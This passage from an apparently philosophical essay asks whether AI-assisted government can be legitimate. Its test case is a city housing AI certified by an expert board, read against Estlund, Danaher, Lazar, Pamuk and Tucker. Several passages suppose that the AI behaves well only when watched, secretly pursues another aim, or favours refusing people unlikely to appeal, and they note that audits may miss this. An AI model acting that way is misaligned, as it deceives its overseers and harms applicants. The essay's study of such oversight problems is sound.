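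This avoids the expert/boss fallacy. It may not avoid the acceptability requirement, because someone has to decide which voters are incompetent, and a test for that ranks citizens just as Mill's proposal does. Estlund could raise the demographic objection against the people who pass. Brennan's principle is more persuasive when applied to officials. The applicant plausibly has a right not to have her place on the list depend on a system that incompetent people checked. That would entitle her to competent certifiers, but not necessarily to be able to tell that they are competent.

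### Whether democracy passes the same test

If a vague suspicion of bias can defeat Mill's proposal, it might defeat democracy too. Estlund answers that unequal votes need a justification that equal votes don't. Under majority rule, the majority on each question rules the minority on that question. Mill's scheme adds a formal and permanent relation in which certain people have more power than certain others. That relation must meet the acceptability requirement, and if it fails, the default is an equal vote for everyone.

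Estlund doesn't think fairness alone can justify coercion, so equal voting must also have some tendency to produce good decisions. But people with qualified views need only all accept that democracy tends to decide better than a random choice would. Other arrangements may be more accurate, but he defends democracy as the most accurate of those that all these people can accept.

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, thinks this objection fails. He proposes a viability constraint, under which an objection to one political arrangement is sound only if it doesn't also show every plausible arrangement to be unjustifiable. He then applies the demographic objection to democracy. Democracy's chief advantage is supposed to be the wisdom of crowds, which he illustrates with Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer,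 each with a 52 per cent chance of being right. A majority vote among more than 2,633 of them is then more reliable than a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time.

Real voters may share biases that cancel this advantage. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that the American public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too gloomy about the economy. He also cites studies suggesting that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. It is at least reasonable to believe that such biases outweigh the wisdom of the crowd, which is all Estlund's standard requires.

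Estlund had already answered a similar challenge from Yuval Eylon, who argued that a lasting majority can be as biased as an educated elite. Estlund replies that majority rule doesn't single anyone out. When a law gives some people extra votes, everyone else can ask "why them and not me?", but a majority is just whichever voters happened to agree. He adds that people outside oppressed minorities have often joined those minorities' cause. He is "not sure" whether, given that history, someone could still reasonably deny that democratic politics beats random selection over time. He is more confident about the democracy his theory describes, whose voters care more about the common good than today's voters do. He thinks majority rule in that democracy, unlike rule by the educated, can be publicly defended as better than chance.

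Mulligan also attacks the idea that equal voting is a default. He points out that American agencies already make rules with the force of criminal law and needn't follow the public's comments on them. And if coercion is what needs justifying, he says, the natural default is no government at all. Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a related conclusion through what he calls a coherence requirement, under which an objection to one scheme isn't qualified if the objector must admit that the only alternative is open to the same objection. Voting must be either equal or unequal, and either kind might favour people with an undetected bias, so the mere possibility of such a bias counts against neither.

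Estlund's default is easier to defend for voting than for the housing board. Without the graduates' extra votes, everyone has one vote, but without the board, someone still has to decide whether to use the AI or which human formula to use instead. No arrangement gives all the residents an equal say over every ranking, so the city has to compare arrangements that all give some people more power than others.

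### Acceptable justifications and assessable evidence

Estlund requires that a justification be acceptable, but he does not require that citizens be able to check the evidence for what their rulers tell them. A justification is acceptable to a point of view if that view contains no qualified ground for rejecting it. Evidence is assessable by a person if she can examine it and judge what it supports. Acceptability and assessability are easy to confuse because people often reject claims they cannot check, but either can be present without the other.

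Estlund models legitimate democratic decisions on jury verdicts. A jailer who wasn't in court cannot weigh the testimony, but he still has a duty to hold the convicted prisoner because properly run trials have some tendency to reach correct verdicts. Within limits, he has this duty even if the jury made a mistake. He can accept the trial as a reason for holding the prisoner without being able to assess the case himself.

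For the reverse case, suppose the city published a one-page rule that puts large families first because scripture commands people to have many children. Any resident could check what scripture says and whether the city was following the rule, but an unbeliever would still have a qualified objection to the rule.

Estlund's requirement therefore does not directly give the applicant a right to judge the tests for herself. Opacity matters to his argument only indirectly, because it leaves doubts unanswered, though John Danaher, who applies the argument to algorithms, gives opacity a larger role.

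### What the board may claim

The city wants to claim that the board can tell that the system is aligned. To do that, the members must be able to predict how the system will behave when nobody is watching, which is a technical question, and judge whether that behaviour serves the right ends, which is a moral one. If the system treats overcrowding as a greater hardship than ten years of waiting, a degree in machine learning doesn't help anyone decide whether that is right.

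As Lippert-Rasmussen notes, Estlund's ban on invidious comparisons covers only normative wisdom, not other kinds of knowledge. Estlund says that technical expertise is easier to grant, but that less would follow from it about who may rule. The city could therefore strengthen its case by having the elected council define need and the board check only whether the system follows that definition. The board would then make no claim to superior moral wisdom. Its technical claim would still have to satisfy the general requirement, because that requirement also covers facts.

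The claim is weak in version B, where the board publishes only its verdict. A resident might suspect that a member owns shares in the vendor, that all five trained at similar companies, or that people who get onto such boards share some blind spot. She has no evidence for these suspicions, but the city has published nothing that would address them. They are qualified by the standard Estlund applied to Mill's graduates, so the city may not base the rankings on the board's ability to tell, even if the board is excellent.

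In version C the board also publishes its members' dissents, their conflicts of interest and its past record. This resembles the reformer's attempt to correct the sample of graduates. If the register of interests is reliable and shows no shares in the vendor, a resident who goes on insisting that the members own some no longer has a qualified objection. But she can still suspect a blind spot that nobody has detected, and Estlund let exactly that kind of suspicion defeat Mill. The dissent makes things worse for the city. A member who saw all the evidence and voted against certification surely has a qualified point of view. Taken strictly, then, the requirement rejects the board's claim in version C as well. (The board gains nothing by concealing the dissent, as it does in version B, since an objection counts even if nobody hears it.)

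That strict result depends on letting objectors appeal to biases for which they have no evidence. Mulligan thinks this makes it far too easy for an objection to count as reasonable. He would require the objector to have some evidence, though it needn't be decisive. Demanding evidence from the applicant would be unfair in version B, because the board is withholding it, but much fairer in version C, where she can look at the register, the record and the reasons for the dissent. If what counts as a qualified doubt depends on what the doubter could find out, version C can pass where version B fails. Estlund doesn't draw this conclusion, but he concedes that correcting the sample of graduates would deprive sceptics of their stated reasons for doubt, which suggests that available evidence makes some difference.

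Democracy has to be recognisably better than random, and the city could make a similarly weak claim for the board, that a board chosen in this way catches misaligned systems more often than chance would. Version C gives residents some evidence for judging that claim. Suppose the board has judged 40 systems and later events have confirmed 34 of its verdicts. Anyone can understand that figure, but it is easy to read too much into it. If 34 of the systems were sound, a board that approved all 40 would also have been right 34 times. And a system that misbehaves only when nobody is checking may never be identified as a failure.

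It is also doubtful that the board is an epistocracy of the kind Estlund opposes. Lippert-Rasmussen describes milder kinds, including one in which judges' votes count for more in referendums on criminal justice and teachers' votes count for more in referendums on schools. The board's power is similarly limited, since its members have a special say over one question and no more say than the applicant over the rest. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that Estlund can exclude such modest schemes. He also notes that if nearly everyone in a country were a Nazi, the few who weren't could claim to know better, and the only objections would come from disqualified views. Estlund can accept that case, because passing his test isn't sufficient for legitimacy, but the modest schemes are a more serious difficulty for him.

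Estlund says he isn't sure he would want to reject the greater formal power of legislators, judges and appointed officials. The board could likewise hold its power because an elected council appointed it, without anyone claiming that its members are wiser than their neighbours. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy produces epistocratic rule anyway, through mechanisms that avoid both the demographic objection and the objection from disagreement about who is wise. On either view, the applicant must be able to accept how the city chose the board, which is easier than accepting that these five people know best. But the council presumably chose them for their expertise, so a resident who doubts that the council can recognise expertise in AI still faces the original problem.

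### Rejecting epistocracy without the requirement

Some philosophers think the authority tenet fails for reasons unrelated to acceptability. Lippert-Rasmussen's own argument concerns the options open to different rulers. Suppose experts would choose a housing scheme worth 100 if everybody cooperated, but it delivers only 70 because residents who had no part in the decision cooperate half-heartedly. If the residents' own choice would deliver 80, the experts' better knowledge doesn't justify putting them in charge. This argument is convincing but limited, because it wouldn't apply if residents cooperated just as readily with the experts.

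Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority is supposed to solve a problem for the people who obey, such as their being bad at judging some matter themselves. He argues that it is justified only if a policy of obeying the expert doesn't leave them facing very similar problems. The applicant has this kind of problem, since she needs a board because she cannot tell from the tests whether the AI is aligned. If she could identify a good board only by checking its verdicts against the tests, the board would be no help to her. In version B, she has little else to judge the board by except how the city appointed its members. In version C, she can use abilities she already has, such as noticing a conflict of interest or asking how often the board has been wrong. That gives the city a reason to prefer version C even if Estlund's requirement is mistaken.

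Unlike Estlund, Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a ground of legitimate political authority. But she also argues that many political decisions concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise isn't available. In those cases, she thinks legitimacy depends on people being accountable to one another. If the alignment of an AI is one of those issues, the board cannot rely on its superior knowledge for legitimacy and owes the applicant some kind of answer.

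## The argument that power must be explained to those under it

Suppose the housing AI ranks all 9,000 households exactly as the law requires, but nobody can explain to the applicant how it does so. Several philosophers think she still has a complaint, because people have a claim to some understanding of the power others hold over them. She would have no complaint if legitimacy depended only on good results.

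*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) calls opacity "a legitimacy defect", however accurate the system. Some opacity comes from statistical reasoning that lay people and often experts cannot follow, and some comes from companies that keep their models, data and prompts secret. Abiri objects that the public cannot form the beliefs that give a government rightful authority unless people can see, in terms they understand, how the system decides. This makes legitimacy depend on what people believe, and a city with a persuasive spokesman could produce the required beliefs about a bad system. An argument against opacity needs to show that opacity makes power unjustified even when the public is content.

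### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

The best-known attempt is Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He borrows the word "algocracy" from sociology for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. A tax office whose software picks out returns for auditors is partly algocratic, even if the auditors can overrule it. Danaher sets aside privacy, which he thinks has had more than its share of attention, and concentrates on whether people can follow what these systems do.

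His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can participate in it and comprehend it.
- The more governments rely on algocratic systems, the less people can do either.
- Relying on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher speaks of a threat because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, so a gain in one can make up for some loss in the other. Software may catch tax evaders whom an understaffed office would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that it may also treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases do. Danaher takes both points seriously and doesn't ask governments to scrap the systems.

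He gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and agencies keep many algorithms hidden, to stop people from gaming them or to protect trade secrets. Machine learning systems form their own rules from data, and their programmers often can't say why a system produced a particular output. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so a result may depend on many interacting programs that nobody has time to work through. Binns's point about simpler, interpretable models is a fair answer for a scoring formula that fits on a page, but not for a large language model that drafts regulations.

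Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. The company's software assigns each item to any shelf with space and tracks it by barcode, so a book may sit beside a frying pan. The workers know the arrangement is meant to save space and time, but they can't find anything without the software's directions.

For Danaher, comprehension requires more than knowing a system's general rationale, though not an extremely detailed understanding. A government would not satisfy the first premise by telling taxpayers only that its software identifies the people most likely to be evading tax. He thinks a state fails to respect citizens as moral equals if it coerces them merely on the ground that a system tends to get good results. They must be able to scrutinise and argue about the factors that enable it to get those results.

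"The AI ranks households by need" is a coarse description of how the city's system decides. "The AI gives more weight to overcrowding than to years of waiting, and counts a box room as a bedroom" is more detailed, and the applicant can dispute it. Both descriptions concern decisions, but the factors that enable a system to get good results might also include how its developers trained it and how it behaves when nobody is checking. If Danaher means those too, he is asking that applicants be able to assess the evidence that the system is aligned. The city could easily publish the weights in its ranking, but it could hardly make every resident competent to judge the training. Danaher doesn't say how much of this his demand covers.

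### Whether Estlund's requirement supports Danaher

Danaher bases his first premise partly on Estlund, who holds that power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Danaher reads this as a demand for reasons that the people affected can access and understand. In a footnote he sets aside Estlund's separate worry that people may reasonably suspect a group that claims to know better, which he thinks applies only to a stable class of generally superior people. He follows Lippert-Rasmussen in using "epistocracy" for any arrangement that favours some people's judgement because they know more, even if only about one narrow question.

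Danaher's version of Estlund's argument leaves out the part that would help him most. As the jailer example showed, a justification can be acceptable to someone who doesn't understand what lies behind it. But people could suspect those who build or certify a government's AI of hidden biases, as they might suspect Mill's graduates, and opacity leaves those suspicions unanswered. A resident who suspects that the housing AI's developers share a blind spot therefore has a better case under Estlund's argument than under Danaher's version.

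The first premise then has to rest on moral equality. A city may insult its residents if it tells them only that the system works. But it can also show respect by giving everyone the same right to object, get a hearing and vote out the council, and none of these rights requires everyone to understand the system.

### Expert review, and a personal assistant

An obvious remedy is for humans to review what the algorithm does. When Danaher was writing, European data protection law already restricted significant decisions based only on automated processing. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz had proposed that anyone an algorithm targets should receive notice, a chance to examine the evidence and the algorithm's logic, and an appeal to an impartial adjudicator.

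Danaher doubts that review would work. If nobody can interpret the system, a reviewer has no basis for judging its decisions. If experts can interpret it, most citizens and most judges still can't, and they would seldom be confident enough to challenge the experts. Citizens would then depend on a new elite instead of an algorithm, and rule by algorithm would have become epistocracy. In the housing city, that elite would be the board of five.

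This objection relies on Danaher's broad definition of epistocracy. If any reliance on people who know more is epistocracy, then a court that defers to a pathologist is practising it too. Even Estlund hesitated to reject the special powers of judges and appointed officials. Danaher needs a further reason why depending on five removable experts for one question makes power illegitimate. He grants that public decisions already depend on experts, but he regards this as a compromise that people should probably overcome if they can, and he fears that AI will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. That is a good reason to watch the gap, but it doesn't show that the compromise is illegitimate.

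His other remedies are meant to help citizens directly. Drugs or implants that improve thinking might bring ordinary people closer to the experts, but unless they raised people above normal human limits, they wouldn't help with reasoning that no human can follow. Recording officials with one's own devices would produce data without explaining it. Merging human minds with the algorithms is speculative, and he suspects it would leave no individual citizens for a liberal state to respect. He thinks the most viable remedy combines a legal requirement that humans be able to review the systems with enhancing citizens so that they don't depend on the reviewers. He is not optimistic that the enhancement will come in time.

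The remedy that looks most plausible today is a private AI assistant that helps each citizen understand the other algorithms in her life. The applicant could now give the board's several thousand pages to a commercial chatbot and ask what they show. Danaher had three doubts about such assistants. Large organisations would still control most of the data. People would still need others to build their assistants, so they would still depend on experts. And the people who did best might be those who deferred most to their assistants. At the time, human-computer teams played the best chess, and strong human players were often a handicap because they second-guessed the machine.

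One could answer that an assistant extends its user's mind, as a notebook can extend her memory. Danaher thinks this theory is too controversial to base a political solution on. In any case, he holds that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, and someone who gets the right answer from a calculator hasn't consciously understood the steps.

If the applicant doubts that the housing AI behaves well when nobody is checking, she has the same reason to doubt an assistant she understands no better, especially if the same vendor sells both. If the board certifies the assistant, she again has to trust the board. She could consult assistants from rival companies and look more closely at the points where they disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

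An AI assistant helps a citizen most with explanations she can check, so it is a much better guide to an agency's decision than to the evidence that the agency's AI is aligned. If the assistant reports that the agency counted her box room as a bedroom, she can look up the rule and compare it with her flat. But she has nothing to compare with its report that a study of the AI's internals is sound.

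### Lazar's publicity requirement

Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues for explanation without borrowing from Estlund. Of his three questions about power (what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who may hold it), good results answer only the first. Power can still be objectionable if its holder ignores the proper limits and procedures, or if the wrong person holds it. (Lazar calls the "how" standard legitimacy and the "who" standard authority. Both bear on whether coercion is permissible, so both belong to legitimacy in Estlund's sense.)

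He then defends what he calls a publicity requirement. Where power governs people and the stakes are high, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the right people hold it and that they use it properly. He gives several reasons:

- People can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell when officials break them.
- Equality between people depends partly on how they understand their relations. Lazar thinks that if residents have no way of telling whether the city treats them as equals, they don't stand in equal relations with it.
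- Citizens authorise officials much as a person consents to something. Consent is doubtful when the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and others need some way of knowing that she gave it and hasn't withdrawn it.

Lazar illustrates the last point with a town that uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random. The town notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter she didn't drop. The constable can't back up his claim to authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

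The example is persuasive, but it supports something weaker than a general duty to explain. A badge and a public register would solve the problem by giving the passer-by evidence of the constable's standing, and she wouldn't need to understand the software that made the selection. Checking that evidence is much closer to second-order assessment than to examining an algorithm.

Lazar accepts something like this. He doesn't think the city must explain the inner workings of a complex model, and a system may satisfy publicity without an explanation of every decision, as long as explanations are available on demand. The whole community is owed them, not just the person who lost out. They should cover the rules the system applied, the data it relied on, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a slight change in the inputs would have reversed the result, and which humans were responsible. In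 Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices of welfare debts. A class action revealed that it had averaged their incomes under a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied, an error people could recognize without understanding machine learning.

Most of these demands concern decisions and the people behind them, but Lazar also wants explanations to show that a system decides for the right reasons and does so robustly. Those are claims about how the AI would behave in cases nobody has seen yet, so they belong with the evidence of alignment. The housing board probably could not support them without some of the technical explanation that Lazar says publicity does not require.

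Binns, like Rawls, cares mainly about whether a decision can be justified. Lazar replies that justifying the outcome doesn't settle whether power was exercised in the right way or by the right people, and that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. He compares a community that relies on opaque models to a person who lives by her horoscope. Even if everything goes well for her, she governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

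The usual counterexample is medicine, where most patients would prefer a treatment that works, even if nobody understands why, to one that is understood but works less well. Lazar answers that medicine has three features that government often lacks: trials can verify the treatment, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because software predicts a new arrest, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The housing AI can be tested only in part. Inspectors could visit a sample of homes to see whether its rankings track overcrowding, but no trial can directly show how it behaves when nobody is checking. By Lazar's own standard, then, opacity is hardest to accept in the evidence that an AI is aligned, which is also where ordinary citizens are least able to remove it.

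He concedes that officials may explain a decision privately to elected representatives when publishing the explanation would let people game a system or would expose military secrets. That seems sensible for an army. It also means that the publicity requirement is sometimes met when representatives see the explanation on citizens' behalf, and a city could ask why trusted certifiers may not do the same.

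### Publicity in agencies and courts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases a similar demand on equality. He holds that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals, because they disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests. He applied this mainly to legislatures. Theorists who extend it to agencies and courts derive three conditions: a decision must serve the ends of the democratic lawmaker, it must rest on reasons that connect those ends to the case, and the people affected must have access to those reasons.

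Machine learning can fail the second condition as well as the third. Police who fine a driver because a camera measured her speed have a reason that concerns her, but they lack one if they fine her because she drives a sports car and sports car drivers often speed. A system that classifies people by their statistical resemblance to others also risks judging them without such a reason. The applicant could object if the AI ranked her low because people in her postcode usually find homes elsewhere, even if the prediction were accurate.

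The argument need not rule out every opaque step. A police officer who recognises a driver from her licence can't explain how he recognised her face, and nobody minds if a camera that does the same job is equally opaque. A city could use opaque tools if it decided openly to introduce them, gave its reasons, and kept the tools out of the bodies that hear appeals. The applicant could then read why the council chose the AI and take her case to a tribunal whose members give reasons.

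This is a workable standard for decisions, and more realistic than asking everyone to understand the model, but it moves the problem of alignment to an earlier stage. One of the council's reasons for introducing the AI must be that it ranks by need, and the council presumably believes this because the board said so. If the AI has come to favour refusing people who are unlikely to appeal, those errors are unlikely to reach an appeal tribunal that could correct them.

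### How much people understand already

A natural reply to Danaher is that citizens and officials have never understood much about how government decides. Few voters could explain how their tax bill came about, and legislators vote on bills they haven't read. If legitimacy requires comprehension, human government fails too, and it seems arbitrary to complain only when a computer is involved. Officials understand the new AI systems no better. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites researchers who found that agencies "know nothing" about how their AI systems model what they predict.

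A related objection is that human minds are opaque too, since people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lazar answers that explaining an official decision doesn't require access to anyone's private thoughts. An official can say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her, and the people running an algorithmic system could give the same information. He adds that legitimacy comes in degrees, so widespread ignorance doesn't excuse making matters worse.

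The reply succeeds against a requirement that every citizen understand every procedure, but it is weaker against a requirement that someone outside the government be able to. A voter who has never read the tax code is protected by accountants, journalists and opposition politicians who have read it and are motivated to expose mistakes. If an AI's reasoning is secret or too complex for any of them to follow, she loses this protection, even though she understands no less than before.

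### Opacity and the duties of officials

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, makes a more basic objection to Danaher. He agrees that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only because opaque government leads to breaches of obligations to the public and of the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant way, so he concludes that the standards for human government don't apply to them with quite the same force, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs to find new grounds.

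This view is appealing because a minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital wrongs the patients, to whom she owes an answer, while software has no such duty to breach.

But people still make decisions in AI-assisted rule. The council decided to use the housing AI, the agency enforces its rankings, and the board certified it. If the law entitles the applicant to reasons for a refusal, the agency still owes her those reasons even if it chose a tool that can't supply them. Volkov's argument is more troubling for a government run entirely by algorithms. For the housing city, it mostly shows who should receive the complaint. It also makes opacity easier to defend where there is no duty to explain, since the agency may owe the applicant reasons for her ranking but not an account of the model's internals.

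### Justifying decisions without showing how the AI reached them

Some critics of transparency would replace it with what they call justifiability, which means understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct rather than how the algorithm reached it. These can differ because algorithms usually rely on proxies. For example, shared meals might be most of what makes life worth living for a cancer patient. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would leave him unable to enjoy food, so palliative care suits him better. An AI recommends palliative care partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with such preferences. If the system were transparent, he would learn that his ethnicity counted and might reject good advice, whereas a justifiable system would explain that chemotherapy would take away his enjoyment of meals.

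The proposal pairs an opaque model with a second model that produces an argument for each recommendation on its merits, whether or not the argument reflects how the opaque model reached it. A human decision-maker then judges the argument. The proposal's defenders expect arguments for bad recommendations to contain false claims or faulty inferences that an expert could often catch. They think this works at least as well as transparency for making decisions fair, helping people plan, letting them challenge a result and giving them reason to trust whoever uses the AI.

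The defenders' hardest case is a bank whose AI rejects a black applicant with a credit score of 680. The stated reason is that the score is below 720, but the AI rejects similar white applicants only below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each rejection looks reasonable by itself. The defenders propose auditing the stated reasons across many cases for consistency. They would also have auditors examine the training data and validation methods, but see no need to look inside the model.

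This proposal is an attractive response to the applicant's complaint about her ranking. She mainly wants to know whether the ranking is right, and a sound argument based on the size of her flat would help her more than a diagram of a neural network. An audit would also show whether other families in similar flats got the same treatment.

Auditing an AI's justifications is a poor substitute for evidence of alignment. A system that pursues the wrong end can still produce respectable reasons, and the audit detects the problem only if those reasons conflict across the cases that the auditors compare. If the system behaves well during audits and badly afterwards, they may find nothing. The proposal also assumes that a competent human considers each argument and can refuse the recommendation. In the housing city, the AI's rules are binding and nobody has that role. To predict what the system will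 do next, the board needs some knowledge of what causes its decisions, which a justification doesn't provide because it needn't match those causes.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk is also suspicious of technical explanation, but she is more interested in what people can do to those in power. She starts with two kinds of explanation that computer scientists have developed. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the result, such as that the applicant would have ranked higher with one more child in the flat. Transparency means disclosing the model's structure and how much each input contributed, often through a simpler model that approximates it.

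Counterfactuals can be useful, but Pamuk points out that they also give the state more power over people. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to review foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half of this policy, called "Catch and Revoke". If it told students which phrases had led it to revoke their visas, others would learn to avoid those phrases, but this would not help anyone judge whether the policy was justified.

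Transparency mostly empowers the experts who can interpret what officials disclose, and many of them work for the companies that sell the systems. Pamuk's example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk that a child is suffering maltreatment. The county was unusually open about the tool, and its designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and found that staff had mitigated these disparities only because they distrusted the tool. This left the public with an unresolved argument among academics. Danaher has a similar worry about a new elite, and the same problem could arise under version A, in which the board publishes everything.

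She proposes that officials give a system-level justification, which defends the whole arrangement of data, algorithm, staff and results by appeal to values that citizens can argue about. She distinguishes five things that officials might justify. In the housing city they would look like this:

| What officials could justify | In the housing city | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The result in one case | Why the applicant is number 2,300 | A decision |
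| The decision rule | Why overcrowding outweighs years of waiting | Decisions in general |
| The measure the system optimises | Why missing bedrooms should stand for need | The ends the AI is supposed to serve |
| How, and how well, training made it optimise that measure | Whether the AI really ranks by missing bedrooms | Evidence of alignment |
| The effects on society | Which groups moved up or down the list | Policy, and partly evidence of alignment |

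Pamuk thinks other approaches concentrate too much on the first two, and wants officials to concentrate on the last three. Her best example is the algorithm the British government used to predict grades after it cancelled school-leaving exams during the pandemic. The algorithm used each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their pupils and pupils' earlier exams. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. When the government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution close to that of past years, people could connect those aims to the results. There were protests, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

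Pamuk uses the case against Lazar. By her account, the algorithm passed his tests of procedure and authority because the minister had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on any ground the law prohibits. The public still rejected it because it favoured private schools. Pamuk concludes that officials must answer to standards that citizens set through politics, as well as to existing law. She is right that a system can satisfy every procedural rule and still distribute burdens unfairly. It is less clear whether this makes the system illegitimate or merely a bad policy, since legitimate governments often adopt bad policies.

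System-level justification lets the applicant judge whether missing bedrooms are a sensible measure of need, and see from published figures whether disabled people or large families have moved down the list. She needs no technical training for either, and she could come to doubt the board's verdict if she saw a suspicious pattern.

The fourth row of the table is different. Pamuk acknowledges that the exam algorithm wasn't a machine learning system, and critics could trace its results to choices its designers had made. Nobody wondered whether it was secretly pursuing another aim. With the housing AI, officials could defend ranking by missing bedrooms very well in public while the system ranked by something else. Published outcomes would reveal this only if the difference showed up in the figures. Otherwise the residents would have to rely on people who can examine the training and the tests.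 Pamuk proposes that officials explain "how well" training worked, but at that point her proposal would depend on the experts she hoped to make less powerful.

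## The case for delegation to expert certifiers under fair procedures

Defenders of delegation think AI-assisted rule can be legitimate even though most citizens must rely on other people to examine an AI's training and tests. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates, although few voters could follow the economic models the bankers use. On this view, the applicant is owed an equal say in whether the certifying board exists, what it may do and when it should end, but not an understanding of the evidence. If she has that say, even version B, in which the board publishes only its verdict, could be legitimate.

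### An equal say over who decides

Stone and Mittelstadt apply this argument to automated decision systems. They think power is objectionable when it lets some people decide for others, and that democracy answers the objection by giving everyone equal influence. Competence doesn't answer it, just as a passer-by who could set bail accurately still isn't entitled to set it.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that legitimate rule leaves room for experts. The critical decisions for legitimacy, in their view, are who should hold power and within what limits, and citizens and their representatives can make those decisions without settling technical questions. The state decides who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are unlawful, but it doesn't set each customer's premium. Legislatures could likewise set general guidelines for an automated system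 and let experts work out how to comply.

Representatives have more influence than the people who elect them, so equal influence requires more than an election. Stone and Mittelstadt follow the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who holds that the people should choose their representatives, determine the policies those representatives enact and be able to contest their decisions. No democracy fully achieves this, partly because wealth is unequal, and they conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees. The housing board would therefore inherit the council's defects. If property developers had paid for most of the councillors' campaigns, residents would still have less than an equal say, even if the council followed every rule when it voted to set up the board.

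Cerovac (2021), in *Public Reason, Expertise and the Transformative Power of Deliberation*, adapts Plato's comparison of a state to a ship. Plato wanted the captain to rule because only the captain can navigate, but Cerovac would let the passengers choose the destination as equals and leave the steering to the captain. He thinks citizens can publicly agree on who the experts in medicine or engineering are, but not on who the moral experts are. He defends even a supreme court's veto partly on the ground that elected branches of government appoint the judges. The comparison fits a housing board that only checks the AI against the council's definition of need, except that residents may have no easy way to tell whether the AI is ranking by need, while passengers can see whether they have reached the right port.

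The certifier might also be a private firm. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes how German constitutional law traces public power back to the voters. Any interference with freedom or property needs a statute, and the officials who carry it out must owe their posts to a government that parliament put in office. Private bodies may exercise delegated powers only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. Expertise can therefore be a reason for parliament to choose an outside body, but it doesn't replace parliament's decision.

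A further argument for delegation is that citizens may not always be able to recognise legitimacy. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that a government can be legitimate, or illegitimate, when people of average ability are in no position to know it. One of his examples is a talented student whose college discriminates against him so subtly that he, his tutors and his classmates all conclude he lacked ability. The injustice is real, although the people involved may be unable to see it. If an institution's legitimacy depends partly on whether it treats people justly, people could also be unable to tell whether it is legitimate.

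This would remove one objection to version B, but it wouldn't show that equal influence is enough. Brinkmann points out that giving up the demand for transparency helps instrumentalism, the view that power should go wherever it produces the best results. An instrumentalist would let an excellent board rule even if nobody had voted for it. Defenders of fair delegation have to reject that. They also have good reason to want at least the fairness of the delegation to be visible, because the applicant can't use her equal say if she doesn't know that the board exists or who can abolish it.

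### Tucker's conditions for independent agencies

Central banks are the obvious precedent for such delegation. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, works out in detail when it is acceptable. Despite his own career, he thinks unelected officials hold too much government power. Voters can remove a failing government without losing faith in the system of government, but they can't vote out a central banker.

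*Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, argues that expertise doesn't justify delegation, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians. The better reason for independence is credible commitment. A government may sincerely promise low inflation and then be tempted to stimulate the economy before an election, and people who expect this won't believe the promise. An official who isn't competing for votes, and whose professional reputation depends on keeping inflation low, can make a more believable promise.

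Every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so that problem alone would justify handing almost everything to independent agencies. Tucker therefore argues that legislatures may delegate only when society has broadly settled what it wants, commitment is a real problem, and the agency would not make big choices about distribution or basic values. He thinks financial stability can meet these conditions, while environmental policy divides people too much. Tax and social security fail because they are about who gets what.

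He then sets conditions on how to delegate:

- After public debate, the legislature sets a clear objective that people can monitor.
- The agency's policymakers deliberate and then vote, one vote each. This disperses power and reveals their disagreements to the public.
- The agency interferes with people's freedoms no more than its purpose requires.
- It publishes the principles by which it will use its discretion.
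- It is open enough for the elected assembly to hold it to account, and the assembly decides whether to keep, amend or repeal the whole arrangement.

Tucker counts job security as part of what makes an agency independent. This is nearly the opposite of the requirement, often added by defenders of delegation, that members be removable. In the United States, for example, Congress can bar the president from dismissing an agency's policymakers except "for cause". A mayor who could dismiss certifiers over an unwelcome verdict would soon get favorable verdicts. Under Tucker's conditions, the council should be able to abolish the board or rewrite its mandate, but not to punish a member for voting against certification.

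These restrictions rule out part of the arrangement in the city housing example. The AI writes the rules that turn "need" into a ranking, so it decides whether overcrowding outweighs years of waiting, which is a large distributional choice. If Tucker wouldn't let an independent agency make that choice, he presumably wouldn't let an AI make it with an independent board's approval. The council would have to set the main weights itself.

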